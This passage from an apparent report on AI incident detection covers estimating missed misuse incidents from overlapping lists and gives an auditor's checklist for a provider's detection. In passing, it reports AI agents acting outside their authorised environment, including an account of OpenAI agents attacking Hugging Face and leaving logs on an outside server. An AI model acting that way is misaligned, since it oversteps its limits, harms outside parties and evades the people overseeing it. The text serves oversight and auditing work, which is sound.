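Other kinds of dependence can push the estimate up or down:

| What happens | Logs | Public reports | Both | Estimate | True total |
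|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 200 | 80 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Another 300 incidents evade both channels | 200 | 80 | 40 | 400 | 700 |
| Journalists write about 40 more cases from the provider's own threat reports | 200 | 120 | 80 | 300 | 400 |
| The provider stops 20 of the shared cases before outsiders notice them | 200 | 60 | 20 | 600 | 400 |
| Someone plants 40 false public reports | 200 | 120 | 40 | 600 | 400 |

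Some of these errors are avoidable. The analyst can leave out news stories that began with the provider's own announcement, and can use checks like those for incident databases to remove false reports. Both lists also have to use the same definition of an incident and cover the same period. If the analyst misses ten of the 40 matches, perhaps because the news stories don't name the accounts, the estimate rises to 533.

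A third list, such as tips from other providers, helps to show whether two of the lists overlap more than chance would predict, but it can't reveal incidents that are missing from all three. After these corrections, the estimate is a rough minimum, because the remaining error comes mostly from adversaries and makes the estimate too low. A provider that has found 200 incidents and estimates a total of 400 has good reason to think that it is missing at least half, and it may be missing more.

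The two searches at Anthropic show how dependence can arise without an adversary. The first found three incidents, the second found four, and three were in both, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. But both searches looked for signs of internet access and used AI to sort the transcripts, so if one missed an incident for either of those reasons, the other probably did too.

### A checklist for an outside auditor

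An auditor needs records and tests of their own, because a company's summary of its detection will contain only what the company noticed.

| What to check | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The logs cover every system | A list of all deployments and internal test environments, compared with network and billing records |
| Nobody has altered the logs | Fingerprints that an outside party has held since the entries were made, recomputed for days that the auditor picks |
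| Records last long enough | The deletion rules, and complete records of a few old sessions that the auditor picks |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | The threshold, the harmless traffic used to set it, and results for each kind of misuse |
| Performance against adaptive attackers | The attackers' knowledge and budget, and the results of every round, including the last one before any repair |
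| Performance on planted incidents | A list sealed before the test, the matching alerts, and the kinds of incident nobody planted |
| Staff act on alerts | Times of the alert, the review, the decision and the end of the activity, including for alerts that staff closed without action |
| What the detector leaves unflagged | A random sample of unflagged activity, drawn and read by the auditor |
| What outsiders found first | Every tip, complaint and notice from a victim, with its date and what the provider knew on that date |
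| The estimate of missed incidents | Both lists, the rules for matching them, and the origin of each public report |
| The detector hasn't got worse | Scores of current and older versions on the same protected cases |
| The published count is complete | All confirmed incidents and near misses, including undisclosed ones, with the hours of review and any changes of definition |

The last item should include near misses because they usually outnumber incidents, so a change in their number shows up sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect them systematically, while no such system is widely used for AI. For the times in the table, the auditor should first check that the systems' clocks agree. Pustozerova and colleagues name inconsistent clocks as a problem in reporting incidents with agents, whose parts may run on several machines.

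The random sample mainly shows what the detector treats as normal. The auditor can add a second sample from the riskiest activity, such as security tests run without the usual safeguards.

How well an auditor can measure what the detection misses depends on the terms of access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers how the agents worked together, but not the alert of 27 June, the rebuilt server or the alert of 19 July. An auditor would need information about all three to judge the detection.

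METR's agreement with Anthropic is considerably better. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Congress has had less success. US congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for, or addressed his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year.

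Even an auditor with full access may find that some of the evidence no longer exists. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions "that we were able to recover". Much of the reconstruction came from logs that the agent had left on an outside server. The auditor should note such gaps and mark an item as untested when the evidence for it is missing, so that readers don't take it for a pass.

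An auditor with only a few days should start with the alerts that staff closed without action, because those records already exist and can be read without running new tests. At OpenAI in early July, they would have included the network scan of 27 June.
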